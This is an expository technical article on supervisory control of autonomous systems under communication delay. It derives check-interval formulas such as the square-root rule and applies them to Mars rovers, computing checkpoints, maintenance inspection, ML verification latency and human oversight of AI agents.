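# Supervisory control under communication delay and how often humans must check an autonomous system

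## What supervisory control is and where the delay enters

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and checks progress while the machine runs the moment-to-moment control loop itself. A control loop is the repeated cycle of measuring a state, comparing it with the desired state and acting on the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Under direct remote control, a person is part of this loop. She watches a screen and moves a lever, and the distant robot arm follows. Under supervisory control, she orders the arm to pick up a block, and a computer beside the arm reads the touch sensors and closes the fingers.

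Unlike a direct operator, a supervisor therefore has to decide how long to let the machine work before checking it again. Frequent checks take up her time and may delay the work, while infrequent ones leave errors uncorrected for longer, and later work may build on them. The choice is hardest when reports and commands are slow to arrive, and much of the early thinking about it came from people planning machines for the Moon and the planets. It now also arises with AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to carry out tasks with many steps.

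### Origin and definition

Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* traces remote handling to the 1940s, when Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical linkages that let an operator handle radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. Electrical and hydraulic drives soon replaced the linkages' tapes and cables, and closed-circuit television replaced the window. The operator could then sit any distance away, but greater distance introduced a communication delay. By 1965, university experiments had shown the problems this delay causes, and NASA's Surveyor lunar lander demonstrated them clearly on a real mission.

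Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) observed in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation* that the manipulators of their day spanned distances short enough for real-time control, but that a machine working on the Moon or beyond would have to cope with signal delay and with surroundings its operator could not directly observe. They proposed putting a computer in control of the distant machine, letting it make "limited decisions of its own", and having people on Earth supervise it.

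*A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967), from the same laboratory, gives an example of such limited decisions. It simulated a block, a pair of fingers and a target hole on a computer screen. The operator could steer the fingers with two knobs or start one of three short routines: one grasped and lifted the block, another lowered it and searched for the hole, and the last set it down and let go. The knobs had no effect while a routine ran, but the operator could switch the routine off at any moment. Otherwise, control returned to the operator when the routine finished. McCandlish wanted the human to change from an "operator" to a "supervisor" who issues complex instructions. The remote machine would carry them out or, if it could not, request further instructions.

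Later definitions vary in strictness. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives two. In the strict sense, people set the starting conditions for a computer, receive information from it and adjust it intermittently, while the computer itself closes a control loop through sensors and effectors. In the looser sense, a computer condenses data for display and turns an operator's command into detailed actions. The question of when to check the machine applies mainly to the strict sense, because only the strict sense requires the machine to keep working by itself between checks. *Telerobotics* (Niemeyer, 2016) places designs on a spectrum, with direct control at one extreme and supervisory control at the other.

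Sheridan notes that the machine need not be remote, and that supervisory control helps even when signals arrive without delay, because a computer on the spot can react to an impending collision or a slipping grip faster than a person far away. MIT Sea Grant made a similar case for ocean vehicles. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) cites supervisory control jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban transit and the monitoring of hospital patients.

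Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the computer (by programming or otherwise), monitoring the automatic action for failures, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) includes a sixth, diagnosis, between monitoring and intervention. Diagnosis matters for timing because a supervisor who notices a problem may still need a good while to identify it, and the machine may keep working in the meantime.

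### How long signals take

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so better equipment cannot make them faster. Newsy's *Space Is So Big, Even Speed-Of-Light Messaging Can Seem Slow* puts the round-trip delay for the Apollo Moon landings at 2.7 seconds. This is the time for a report to reach the supervisor plus the time for a command to travel back. The delay to Mars varies with its distance from Earth. Space.com's *How long does it take to get to Mars?* gives a one-way time of 3.03 minutes at the closest possible approach and a greatest distance of 401 million kilometres, which light crosses in 22.3 minutes. Simulated trajectories in McBrayer, Chai and Judd's *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions* give the same maximum of about 22 minutes. The European Space Agency's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* gives "around 24 minutes", which looks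 slightly high.

The last column of the table applies these figures to an imaginary job of 100 small movements. The operator stops after each movement until she has seen the result, and the column includes only the time she spends waiting.

| Place | One way | Round trip | Waiting over 100 movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | about 1.35 seconds | 2.7 seconds | 4.5 minutes |
| Mars, nearest | 3.03 minutes | 6.1 minutes | about 10 hours |
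| Mars, farthest | 22.3 minutes | 44.6 minutes | about 74 hours |

Even the lunar delay makes continuous steering difficult. An operator who pushes an arm towards a target still sees it falling short for 2.7 seconds after she has pushed far enough. She keeps pushing, the arm overshoots, she reverses, and it overshoots the other way. Force feedback makes this worse. Sheridan reports that continuously feeding a delayed force to the hand on the control makes the whole process unstable. In experiments on delayed manipulation, people could escape the oscillation by moving a little and then waiting. Remote driving on the Moon is therefore slow and awkward but possible, and Soviet crews drove the rover Lunokhod 1 from Earth.

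On Mars, waiting for signals would take up most of the mission, and operators could not respond to sudden events in time. When the rover Curiosity landed in 2012, the one-way delay was 13 minutes 48 seconds. ESA's operators explained that if their own orbiter, Mars Express, had reported a problem, they would have learned of it more than 13 minutes later, and even an instant reply would have taken just as long to get back. A whole landing fits within that round trip. The operators therefore loaded the orbiter's commands in advance and left it to operate on its own.

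About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and cuts the communication link. McBrayer and colleagues expect this to disrupt every crewed mission once, for two to three weeks, assuming signals fail within two degrees of the Sun.

### From an error to its correction

A check is an occasion when the supervisor examines the system's state or work and may intervene. The check interval, T, is the working time between consecutive checks. For convenience, we date each check by the system's clock at the moment the system sends its report.

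Suppose a rover makes an error at 10:00 and the next check is at 12:00. Signals take 12 minutes each way, and the supervisor needs 30 minutes to decide what to do.

| Clock | Event | Time since the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The error occurs | 0 |
| 12:00 | Check: the report leaves the rover | 2 h |
| 12:12 | The report reaches Earth | 2 h 12 min |
| 12:42 | The supervisor has decided and sends a command | 2 h 42 min |
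| 12:54 | The command arrives and takes effect | 2 h 54 min |

The time from an error's occurrence until its correction takes effect is the exposure time, here 2 hours 54 minutes. It has two parts. One is the wait for the check. The other is the response lag, d, which runs from the check to the correction and consists of report travel, decision and command travel:

d = 12 + 30 + 12 = 54 minutes

exposure time = wait for the check + d = 120 + 54 = 174 minutes

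An error may wait anywhere from almost no time to almost the full interval T for the next check, depending on when it occurs. If the first check after an error reveals it, the exposure time lies between d and T + d. More frequent checks shorten the wait but not the lag d. Even with a report every minute, this supervisor would still need 54 minutes to correct an error. Signal travel to and from Mars accounts for 24 minutes of the 174-minute maximum exposure time, or about a seventh. On the Moon, the same rover with the same checks and the same half hour of thought would still have a maximum exposure time of about two and a half hours.

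The harm an exposure does depends on what the machine does during it. Some systems finish a stretch of work, report, and stay idle until the supervisor replies. Others keep working. Suppose a rover reports after every two hours of work and receives a reply 54 minutes later. If it stops to wait, it is idle for 54 minutes of each cycle of 2 hours 54 minutes, or 31 percent of its time, even when nothing has gone wrong, but it is still in the state the supervisor examined when her command arrives. If it keeps working, it loses no time, but a command that arrives at 12:54 is based on the rover's state at 12:00, and "turn left" may by then be bad advice. The rover will also have done another 54 minutes of work that builds on any error.

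The exposure time by the clock is 2 hours 54 minutes whether or not the machine halts, but halting limits the work done on a false basis to two hours. The failure rate, the expected number of new errors per unit of working time, partly determines which arrangement wastes less. If a machine seldom errs, halting mostly just leaves it idle. Halting also requires a safe state to halt in. A rover on loose ground may keep sliding after its wheels stop, and a lander in mid-descent cannot stop and wait.

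### Errors that do not yet show

The timeline above depends on the check at 12:00 revealing the error. That was a fair assumption in McCandlish's simulation because he had defined certain failures beforehand and written a test for each. The program printed an error statement if the fingers crushed the block or touched the ground, or if the block came down too hard.

Many errors give no such sign. A latent error is one that has occurred but that a check cannot yet reveal. Its hidden period, h, is the time from its occurrence until a check could first reveal it. Suppose the rover's error at 10:00 has a hidden period of three hours and the supervisor checks every two hours. She finds nothing wrong at 12:00. The 14:00 check is the first that can reveal the error, and her correction takes effect at 14:54, after an exposure of 4 hours 54 minutes.

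Even then she may overlook the error. The detection probability, p, is the chance that one check reveals an error that is present. Coverage, C, is the share of possible errors that a given kind of check can reveal at all. If she checks only the rover's battery and temperature, she will not discover that it photographed the wrong rock, however often she repeats the check.

Such errors are much older than AI agents. Barshi, writing about aviation, borrows Dekker and Woods's phrase for automation that is "strong, silent, and wrong", and observes that people don't know when to intervene because the automation is silent. The problem is harder with learned systems, whose behaviour engineers fit to data or reward instead of writing it out as rules. An engineer could find the faulty step in McCandlish's routines by following the flow chart, but a learned system has no such chart, and its designers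 may be unable to say beforehand what its errors will look like.

Research on supervisory control and artificial intelligence has long overlapped. Sheridan and Ferrell (1969) presented *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators* at an AI conference. Papers from the 2004 AAAI workshop *Supervisory Control of Learning and Adaptive Systems* include work on robots that learned tasks from demonstration and on a soccer-playing learner that people advised in ordinary language.

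### How far a software agent resembles a distant spacecraft

For an AI agent on a server, the signal delay is negligible, since reports and replies can each arrive in a fraction of a second. The lag comes from the supervisor's absence. If she goes home while the agent works, and it sends a report at 18:00 that she reads at 9:00 the next morning, her absence adds 15 hours to the decision step of the timeline. That is about twenty times the longest round-trip signal time to Mars.

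The other source of delay is late evidence. An agent may convert a column of prices into the wrong currency while the program still passes every test, and the mistake may appear only when the accounts fail to balance at the end of the month. This lengthens the hidden period, and constant monitoring does not shorten it unless the supervisor examines something other than the tests and the accounts, such as the conversion itself.

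Like a spacecraft controller, the agent's supervisor acts late and relies on a report of a state that may have changed. The controller's delay comes from the time a signal takes to travel at the speed of light, so she can calculate it years ahead. The agent's supervisor may find her delay hard to predict, but she can shorten it with an alarm or a colleague on the night shift. She can also usually inspect the work at any moment, stop it at once and finish the task by hand, none of which the controller of a Mars rover can do.

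In 54 minutes a rover may cover a short stretch of ground, while a software agent can take more steps than its supervisor could read in that time. The agent may therefore do more damage during the same exposure time. She may have a complete record of its steps, whereas a spacecraft returns only selected measurements over a low-bandwidth link, but her reading speed then limits how much she can check. She can also reverse much of what the agent does by restoring an earlier copy of the files, but she cannot reverse a payment or an email that has already gone out.

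## Calculating how long to wait between checks

A supervisor who can quantify the burden of checking and the harm from uncorrected errors in the same units can calculate the interval between checks that minimizes the total. For now, this calculation assumes that every check reveals every error present.

### The square-root rule

Let c be the loss from one check, r the failure rate in errors per hour of work, and k the loss for each hour that an error stays uncorrected. The losses can be in any common unit, and the examples here use the value of one hour of the machine's work.

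A supervisor who checks every T hours makes 1/T checks per hour. If each check costs c, checking costs c/T per hour. Errors occur at a rate of r per hour. If they are equally likely at every moment, the next check comes an average of T/2 hours after an error. Adding the response lag d gives an average exposure time of T/2 + d.

cost per hour = c/T + rk(T/2 + d)

Lengthening T lowers the first term and raises the second. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, which means −c/T² + rk/2 = 0, or

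T = √(2c/(rk))

Because of the square root, the best interval changes proportionally less than its inputs do. If the machine errs four times as often, the supervisor should check only twice as often.

Suppose a check costs 0.5, the machine makes an error once every 50 hours (r = 0.02), and an uncorrected error costs 5 per hour. Then T = √(1/0.1) = 3.16 hours. The table compares this interval with others, assuming a response lag of 40 minutes.

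| Check every | Cost of checks | Cost of waiting for a check | Cost of the lag | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.617 |
| 2 h | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.417 |
| 3.16 h | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.383 |
| 5 h | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.067 | 0.417 |
| 10 h | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.067 | 0.617 |

At the best interval, the cost of checking equals the cost of errors from waiting. A supervisor can compare the two under her current schedule, and if checking costs far more, she is checking too often. The total cost changes little near its minimum, so stretching the interval from 3.16 to 5 hours adds only about 9 percent.

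Maintenance engineers use the same rule for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as standby generators and stored missiles. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, derives the rule for a unit that fails at random and notes that it has the same form as a classical formula for restocking a warehouse. A manager who pays a fixed charge for each order and a daily charge for storing goods faces the same choice between frequent small costs and slowly growing ones.

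The formula is exact if every error causes its own loss, so that two errors at once cost twice as much as one. The unit in the chapter behaves differently. It either works or has failed, and it cannot fail again until someone replaces it. For such a unit the formula overstates the loss slightly, because it counts second failures that never happen. The overstatement is negligible as long as rT, the expected number of errors per interval, is small. In the example, rT is 0.063. The chapter's exact condition for finding a single failure as cheaply as possible is

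e^(rT) − (1 + rT) = rc/k

which gives 3.13 hours. If the supervisor restores the unit after each failure and wants the lowest cost per hour over a long time, the condition becomes (with restoration itself costing nothing)

1 − (1 + rT)e^(−rT) = rc/k

and the answer is 3.23 hours. Nobody would notice the difference in practice.

The approximation fails when errors are frequent and checks have a high cost. For a machine that errs once an hour on average, with c and k both equal to 5, the square-root rule gives an interval of 1.41 hours, but the second exact condition has no solution. Each check restores the machine for an hour on average, which saves at most 5, and the check costs 5. No schedule is worthwhile, and the supervisor would do better to repair the design or take over the task.

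### What delay does to the interval

The response lag enters the cost function only through the term rkd, which does not depend on the interval T, so the lag does not affect the best T. Two supervisors with identical machines, one on the Moon and one on Mars, would choose the same interval, though the one with the machine on Mars would lose more to each error.

This result depends on the delay leaving c, r and k unchanged. If the machine halts after each stretch of work and waits for a reply, the delay makes every check more expensive. With a 40-minute round trip, an instant decision and an idle hour that costs 1, each check costs 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17. The best interval rises to

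T = √(2 × 1.17/0.1) = 4.83 hours of work

So a halting machine should work for longer between checks when its supervisor is farther away.

The same numbers help decide whether the machine should halt at all. Suppose the harm comes from further work built on the error, so that halting also stops the loss. Then the total loss per hour of work is 0.483 if the machine halts and 0.383 if it carries on. In general, halting is better if an idle hour loses less than √(2crk) + rkd/2. That threshold is 0.35 here, so a machine that loses 1 per idle hour should keep going. If it erred ten times as often, the threshold would be 1.33 and it should stop and wait.

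Delay also affects the interval if harm accelerates. The formula assumes that every hour of exposure adds the same loss, k, but later work may build on an error and make each further hour more harmful. Suppose the loss grows with the square of the exposure time, so that it is 1 after one hour, 4 after two and 9 after three. The average loss per error is then T²/3 + Td + d², and the middle term makes the best interval depend on the lag. With the same c and r as before, the best interval is 3.35 hours without any lag, 3.05 hours with a lag of 40 minutes, and 1.51 hours with a lag of ten hours. With a long lag, every error lasts long enough for its harm to grow quickly, so catching it an hour earlier prevents more loss.

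### Harm that becomes final

Some damage becomes permanent after a certain time. A rover that has turned its solar panels away from the Sun can recover if a correction arrives before its battery is empty, but perhaps not afterwards. Let S be the time from an error until the damage is final. The longest possible exposure time is T + d, so the supervisor needs

T + d < S

If the battery lasts four hours and the response lag is 40 minutes, the operator must check at least every 3 hours 20 minutes. The 3.16-hour interval meets this limit with ten minutes to spare. The 4.83-hour interval for a machine that halts is too long, because the battery keeps draining while the machine waits. About 31 percent of the errors that halt it would become irreversible before the correction arrived. Shortening that interval to the limit raises the cost per hour of work by only 7 percent, which is worthwhile for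 a rover.

Every minute of delay takes a minute off the longest interval the supervisor can allow between checks. If d alone exceeds S, even continuous reports would reach her too late, so the machine needs an onboard sensor and a program that can stop it or put it into a safe state without waiting for her approval. For actions such as sending a payment or an email, S is zero as soon as the action is taken, so any check has to come beforehand.

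A supervisor may also have to limit how often the machine is out of order, because she does not know when she will need it. *Inspection Policies* works through the case of a hospital's standby generator, whose failure matters only if the mains supply also fails. The chapter calculates the cheapest checking interval, and separately the longest interval that keeps the chance of a dead generator during a power cut below a chosen ceiling. For a rare failure with a constant rate, a simple approximation gives the second answer. The generator is out of action for a fraction r(T/2 + d) of the time, where d now includes the repair. To keep this below a ceiling ε, the interval must satisfy

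T < 2(ε/r − d)

If the generator fails once in 10,000 hours, the ceiling is 1 percent and a repair takes 20 hours, someone has to test the generator at least every 160 hours, or slightly more than once a week. If repairs took 100 hours, no testing schedule could meet the ceiling.

### Working out the value of a look in advance

The square-root rule covers checks made to find errors. A supervisor may also check a machine because conditions around it have changed and its settings no longer suit them. In 1970 Sheridan published a procedure that covers both purposes. It calculates how long a supervisor should wait between checks if each check carries a penalty and she resets the controls after each one, using the best information she has. The procedure uses preposterior analysis, a Bayesian method for calculating what a piece of information will be worth before obtaining it.

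In a simple invented example, a distant relay station has to listen to a transmitter that switches at random between two channels, on average once every ten hours. An hour on the right channel is worth 10, and an hour on the wrong one is worth nothing. At each check, the supervisor learns which channel the transmitter is using and tunes the receiver to match. We ignore the signal delay at first.

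Immediately after a look, she is certain of the channel, but she becomes less certain over time because the transmitter may have switched. After t hours, the probability that the transmitter is on the channel she last saw is (1 + e^(−0.2t))/2, which is 91 percent after one hour, 77 percent after three and 57 percent after ten. This probability never falls below 50 percent, so her best setting remains the last channel she saw. The station's expected earnings fall from 10 per hour immediately after a look to 9.1 after one hour, 7.7 after three and 5.7 after ten.

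Next she works out how much another look would increase her expected earnings. She cannot know which channel it will show, but in either case she would tune to that channel and earn 10 per hour again. She can therefore calculate in advance that a look after three hours would raise her expected earnings from 7.7 to 10 per hour. If the payoffs were unequal, she would average over the possible results, weighting each by its probability.

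The last step is to choose the interval, T. For each candidate T, she averages the expected earnings from one look to the next and subtracts c/T, the hourly cost of looking. If a look costs 0.5, the best interval is 1.07 hours, which earns her 9.03 per hour. Looking every 15 minutes earns her 7.88, because the extra looks cost more than they add, and looking every three hours earns her 8.59.

The square-root rule gives almost the same answer. If we count each switch as an error, with r = 0.1 and k = 10, it gives 1.00 hour. The results are close because the chance of being on the wrong channel grows almost linearly at first, as does the expected number of errors in the square-root rule. The results differ more when each look has a high cost. At a cost of 10 per look, the square-root rule gives 4.5 hours and the full calculation gives 6.9. Above a cost of 25, looking is never worthwhile, because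 a supervisor who never looks still picks the right channel half the time, and one look can improve on that by at most 25 in total before its information goes out of date.

Unlike in any of the earlier examples, signal delay here lengthens the best interval between checks. A new setting that takes effect 40 minutes after the observation it is based on is already out of date, so each check is less useful but takes the same effort. The best interval rises from 1.07 to 1.15 hours, and with a ten-hour delay it rises to 3.4 hours. Delay is a reason to check more often when harm accelerates, but less often when the information will be out of date before anyone can use it.

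Sheridan's procedure requires more knowledge than the square-root rule, which needs only c, r and k. The supervisor has to know how likely each state is at each moment after a look, and the value of each setting in each state. She also has to follow the result, which people don't always do. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people with the optimal strategy in a prediction task and found that subjects tended to avoid long intervals even where these were best.

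### The same rule in long computations

A program that runs for days may lose all its work in a crash. To prevent this, it saves its state at intervals and restarts from the latest saved copy, or checkpoint. Saving more often takes more computing time but leaves less work to repeat after a crash.

In 1974 Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, observed that computer centres were choosing the interval by rules of thumb with little justification. He derived

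T = √(2 × time per save × mean time between failures)

This is the square-root rule with different symbols. The term for each check becomes the time a save takes, the failure rate is one divided by the mean time between failures, and k is 1 because an hour of lost work takes an hour to repeat. A supervisor loses the time between an error and the next check, while a crashed program loses the work done since its last save, but both losses average half an interval.

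Young applied the formula to an IBM 360/50 that ran 144 hours a week with an average of two jobs at once and had 19.5 errors a week. He estimated the mean time between failures for a job at 14.72 hours. Each save took 15 seconds, so the best interval between saves was about 21 minutes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) derives the same formula half a century later.

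The approximation requires the interval to be much shorter than the average time between failures, just as the supervisor's rule requires a small rT. In *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, Daly (2006) dropped this assumption and allowed for crashes during a restart and for several crashes in a single stretch of work. He compared his model with simulated runs of a 500-hour computation in which each save took 5 minutes and each restart took 10.

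| Mean time between failures | Best interval, Young's formula | Best interval, Daly's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 24 h | 120 min | 117 min |
| 6 h | 60 min | 57 min |
| 15 min | 12.2 min | 9.1 min |

With a day between failures, the simple model predicted the best interval and the total running time well. It became less accurate with six hours between failures and failed entirely with 15 minutes, while Daly's model still matched the simulations. Daly's formula adds two correction terms to Young's and subtracts the time for a save. A computation that uses it never takes more than 0.2 percent longer than it would with the exact optimum interval.

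The response lag drops out of the supervisor's rule, and Daly found a similar result for restart time. Restart time slightly lengthened the best interval in his simple model, but it had no effect in the fuller one because it multiplies the total running time by the same factor whatever the interval.

Young assumed that a failure becomes apparent essentially when it happens, as a crash does. This assumption matters more for a supervisor who adopts the method, because a program that saves its state after an unnoticed error will also save that error.

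### Uncertain costs and changing failure rates

These formulas assume the failure rate is known and constant, but real failure rates are neither. Young remarked that failures tend to cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they have not.

El-Sayed and Schroeder, in *Checkpoint/Restart in Practice*, tested how much this matters. They simulated a large computation on each of 20 computer systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory, using logs of 23,600 failures over nearly a decade. For each system, they used the whole log to find the fixed interval between saves that would have wasted the least time, and compared it with the interval from Young's formula. In most cases, the time wasted with Young's interval was within 2 percent of the minimum. The formula did no worse for the systems whose failures departed furthest from Young's assumption of randomness, or for computations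 whose saves took as long as an hour.

That comparison used the true average failure rate, which no operator knows in advance, so El-Sayed and Schroeder also tested the formula with wrong values. An estimate wrong by a factor of two, in either direction, increased the wasted time by only 5 to 10 percent. The small increase follows from the square-root rule. If a supervisor uses an interval x times the best one, the total time she loses to checking and waiting is (x + 1/x)/2 times the minimum. A failure rate wrong by a factor of two makes the interval wrong by a factor of 1.41, which adds 6 percent to the lost time. A failure rate wrong by a factor of ten adds 74 percent, and one wrong by a factor of 100 makes the lost time five times the minimum.

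An error in c or k does as much harm as an error in r. An operator can measure how long a save takes in a test run, and a manager can calculate the cost of an hour of a supervisor's attention. The loss per hour of exposure, k, is much harder to estimate because it depends on what the error is, and a supervisor can easily be wrong about it by more than a factor of ten. The robustness that El-Sayed and Schroeder found for computers, where losing an hour of work means repeating that hour, doesn't extend to a supervisor's estimate of k.

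Failure rates also change with time. In the Los Alamos logs, they were often high early in a system's life, while faults in the new hardware and software were still being found, and they sometimes jumped later, for example after a software upgrade. On some systems, a failure was 3.7 times as likely in the week after a network failure as in an average week. El-Sayed and Schroeder recalculated the interval after each failure, using a moving average of recent failures. This did about as well as knowing the true average from the start, and slightly better on two systems whose failure rates varied most. An averaging window of 30 days or more worked on every system.

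If the supervisor knows how the rate will change, she can plan for it. A method that *Inspection Policies* credits to Keller replaces the constant r in the square-root rule with the rate's current value. If a part's failure rate quadruples as it wears out, the gap between checks halves. This too is an approximation, and Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, measured how much such approximations raise the expected cost. For a part that becomes more likely to fail with age, the exact optimum put the first check at 123 time units and the next two after gaps of 77 and 70. Three simpler schedules placed the checks somewhat differently, but each raised the expected cost by less than half a percent. Kaio and Osaki concluded that engineers should use whichever schedule is convenient.

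A new machine has no failure log from which to estimate a failure rate. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a minimax schedule for an unknown probability of failure, one that keeps the cost as low as possible in the worst case. A supervisor can also use the time the machine has run without errors. If her checks have found no failures in 100 hours, a failure rate of 0.03 per hour would have produced that result about 5 percent of the time, so she cannot safely assume that the rate is much lower. With c = 0.5 and k = 5, a rate of 0.03 calls for a check every 2.6 hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the same calculation gives 8.2 hours, provided that the machine is still doing the same kind of work.

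## Calculations for errors that a check can miss

The square-root rule assumes that every check reveals every error present. In practice, a supervisor may overlook visible signs of an error, check before the error has left any sign, or examine something the error never affects. The report is clean in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Checking more often helps catch overlooked errors, does little about errors whose signs appear late, and never reveals errors outside what the check examines.

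The assumption of perfect checks also describes real inspections poorly. In *Delay Time Modelling*, a textbook chapter on industrial maintenance, Wang calls it perhaps the most restrictive assumption in such models and reports that the case studies did not support it.

### Overlooked errors

Suppose each check finds an error with probability p, regardless of what happened at earlier checks. Finding the error then takes 1/p checks on average. The first of these comes T/2 after the error on average, and each further check adds T, so

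mean exposure time = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) + d = T(1/p − 1/2) + d

Putting this into the cost function gives a best interval of

T = √(c/(rk(1/p − 1/2)))

which is the square-root rule again when p is 1. The table uses the earlier example, with c = 0.5 and rk = 0.1, and leaves out the cost of the response lag. Its last column applies to a supervisor who wrongly believes her checks are perfect and so keeps to 3.16 hours.

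| Chance of finding an error, p | Best interval | Mean wait until found | Cost per hour | Cost if she checks every 3.16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 h | 1.58 h | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| 0.9 | 2.86 h | 1.75 h | 0.350 | 0.351 |
| 0.5 | 1.83 h | 2.74 h | 0.548 | 0.632 |
| 0.25 | 1.20 h | 4.18 h | 0.837 | 1.265 |

A supervisor who misses three errors in four should check 2.6 times as often as one who misses none, and the system's errors will still last 2.6 times as long before she finds them. A supervisor who misses only one in ten can ignore the misses when deciding how often to check.

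She could also make each check better. At the best interval, the hourly cost is 2√(crk(1/p − 1/2)), so she should choose the kind of check with the lower value of c(1/p − 1/2). Raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 is worth twice the effort per check, since this value falls from 1.75 to 1.5. Adding a second reviewer who independently finds a quarter of the errors is not quite worth it. The two reviewers together find 44 percent of the errors at double the cost, which gives 1.79, so the second reviewer's time would be slightly better spent on extra checks between the existing ones.

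When checks can miss a fault, exposure also has no upper limit. For the rover with a four-hour battery and a 40-minute response lag, one perfect check every 3 hours 20 minutes was enough to prevent permanent damage. If each check has a 50 percent chance of revealing the fault, the operator needs seven checks in that time, or one about every 28 minutes, to bring the chance of losing the rover to such a fault below 1 percent.

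These calculations assume that each check has an independent chance of finding an error. A supervisor who missed a wrong unit of measurement because she never thinks about units will probably miss it next time too. If her first check finds a quarter of the errors, each error may have had a 25 percent chance of being found, or her check may always reveal one kind of error and never reveal the rest. To find out which, she can plant some known errors and check the same work twice. If she missed errors by chance, the second check should find about a quarter of those that remain, but if it finds none, she needs a different check.

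### Evidence that appears late

Maintenance engineers have a model, called the delay time model, for faults that take time to show. Christer proposed it in 1976 for the upkeep of buildings, and Christer and Waller (1984) extended it to factories in *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems*. The model divides a machine part's life at the moment when an inspector could first recognize a defect. The delay time is the period from that moment until the part breaks down, and is unrelated to signal delay. An inspection has to fall within this period to prevent the breakdown.

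Let F(t) be the probability that a recognizable defect causes a breakdown within a time t. A defect that becomes recognizable t hours before the next inspection will then cause a breakdown before anyone looks with probability F(t). If such defects arise at a steady rate λ and inspections miss nothing, the expected number of breakdowns between inspections is

λ∫₀ᵀ F(t) dt

In Wang's worked example, two defects arise each day, and each causes a breakdown after about 33 days on average if not caught. Every breakdown and every inspection stops the plant for half an hour, and an inspection has a 0.7 probability of finding each defect that is present. With weekly inspections, about 17 percent of defects would end in a breakdown, compared with 10 percent if inspectors missed nothing. Wang concludes from a chart that weekly inspection is best. Solving the formulas directly puts the optimum nearer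 five days, but downtime differs by only about 6 percent between the two schedules.

The delay time depends on the inspection as well as on the part. Wang gives the example of a car whose exhaust falls off because a bracket has rusted through. The driver is in the car the whole time but gets almost no warning, because drivers don't look underneath. A mechanic who looked there could have seen the rust weeks or months earlier.

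An error's hidden period, h, comes before Christer's delay time begins, and the error may already do harm during it. When the hidden period ends, the next check is T/2 away on average, so with checks that miss nothing from then on,

mean exposure time = h + T/2 + d

The check interval affects only the middle term. If the hidden period h is 100 hours, a supervisor who checks every 3.16 hours with a 40-minute lag has a mean exposure time of 102.2 hours. Checking every minute would reduce it to 100.7 hours but require nearly 200 times as many checks. Like the response lag, the hidden period does not appear in the formula for the best interval.

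It does matter where harm becomes final after a time S. The requirement T + d < S becomes

h + T + d < S

If the rover's fault takes two hours to show in its reports, the longest safe interval between checks falls from 3 hours 20 minutes to 1 hour 20 minutes. If h + d exceeds S, no schedule of checks is frequent enough. The hidden period can be very long in spaceflight. NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor months after sending it the faulty commands that caused the loss. The remedy is to check something that shows the error sooner, as the mechanic does by looking under the car.

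### Predictions that nobody can mark yet

Many learned systems predict outcomes that become known only later, such as whether a card payment was fraudulent. Researchers call the time between a prediction and the arrival of the correct answer verification latency. For a supervisor who judges the system by its accuracy, this is a hidden period.

The delay before an error comes to light can be long, and it varies widely. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues found that investigators using a working fraud-detection system had blocked only 1 percent of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30 percent within a day, though they blocked most within a week to ten days. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) reports a finding by Cabral, Minku and colleagues on models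 that predict which software changes will introduce defects. The defects took from a day to more than 11 years to come to light, with medians typically around 90 days or less.

Developers cannot wait 11 years, so they assume a change is clean if no defect has appeared after a fixed period. *IRJIT* (2022) points out that some of these changes later prove defective. A longer waiting period gives more accurate answers, but about an older version of the system. Cabral and colleagues considered 90 days a good compromise.

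In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated what this latency does to an alarm. Their model used survey answers from technology workers to predict who had sought treatment for a mental-health condition. Over 20 steps of about 1.7 days each, they gradually weakened the link between having a condition that interferes with work and seeking treatment, as might happen if people lost faith in treatment. The share of the model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78 to 69 percent. They set an alarm to go off once this share had fallen by more than five percentage points.

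| Correct answers arrive | First alarm |
|---|---|
| At once | Step 6 (about day 10) |
| After a week | Step 10 (about day 17) |
| After a month | None within the 20 steps |
| After a year | None within the 20 steps |

The alarm at step 6 was partly luck, because accuracy recovered over the next three steps and the alarm went off continuously only from step 10, or from step 14 with a week's latency. The exact steps mean little because this is a single simulated decline, but the four-step shift follows from the latency. With a month's latency, the decline at step 6 would have shown at about step 24, however often anyone recalculated the score.

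Lafrance and colleagues also tried monitors that need no answers because they only test whether the data entering the model have changed. None gave a reliable alarm. The simulation guaranteed this result, since it changed what the survey responses meant but not how often each occurred. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, found the same limit after adding artificial changes to about 590,000 real card transactions. His monitors detected the changes in every test window when the inputs shifted, but missed them when only the relation between inputs and fraud changed. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to cause the second kind of change by making their payments look like everyone else's.

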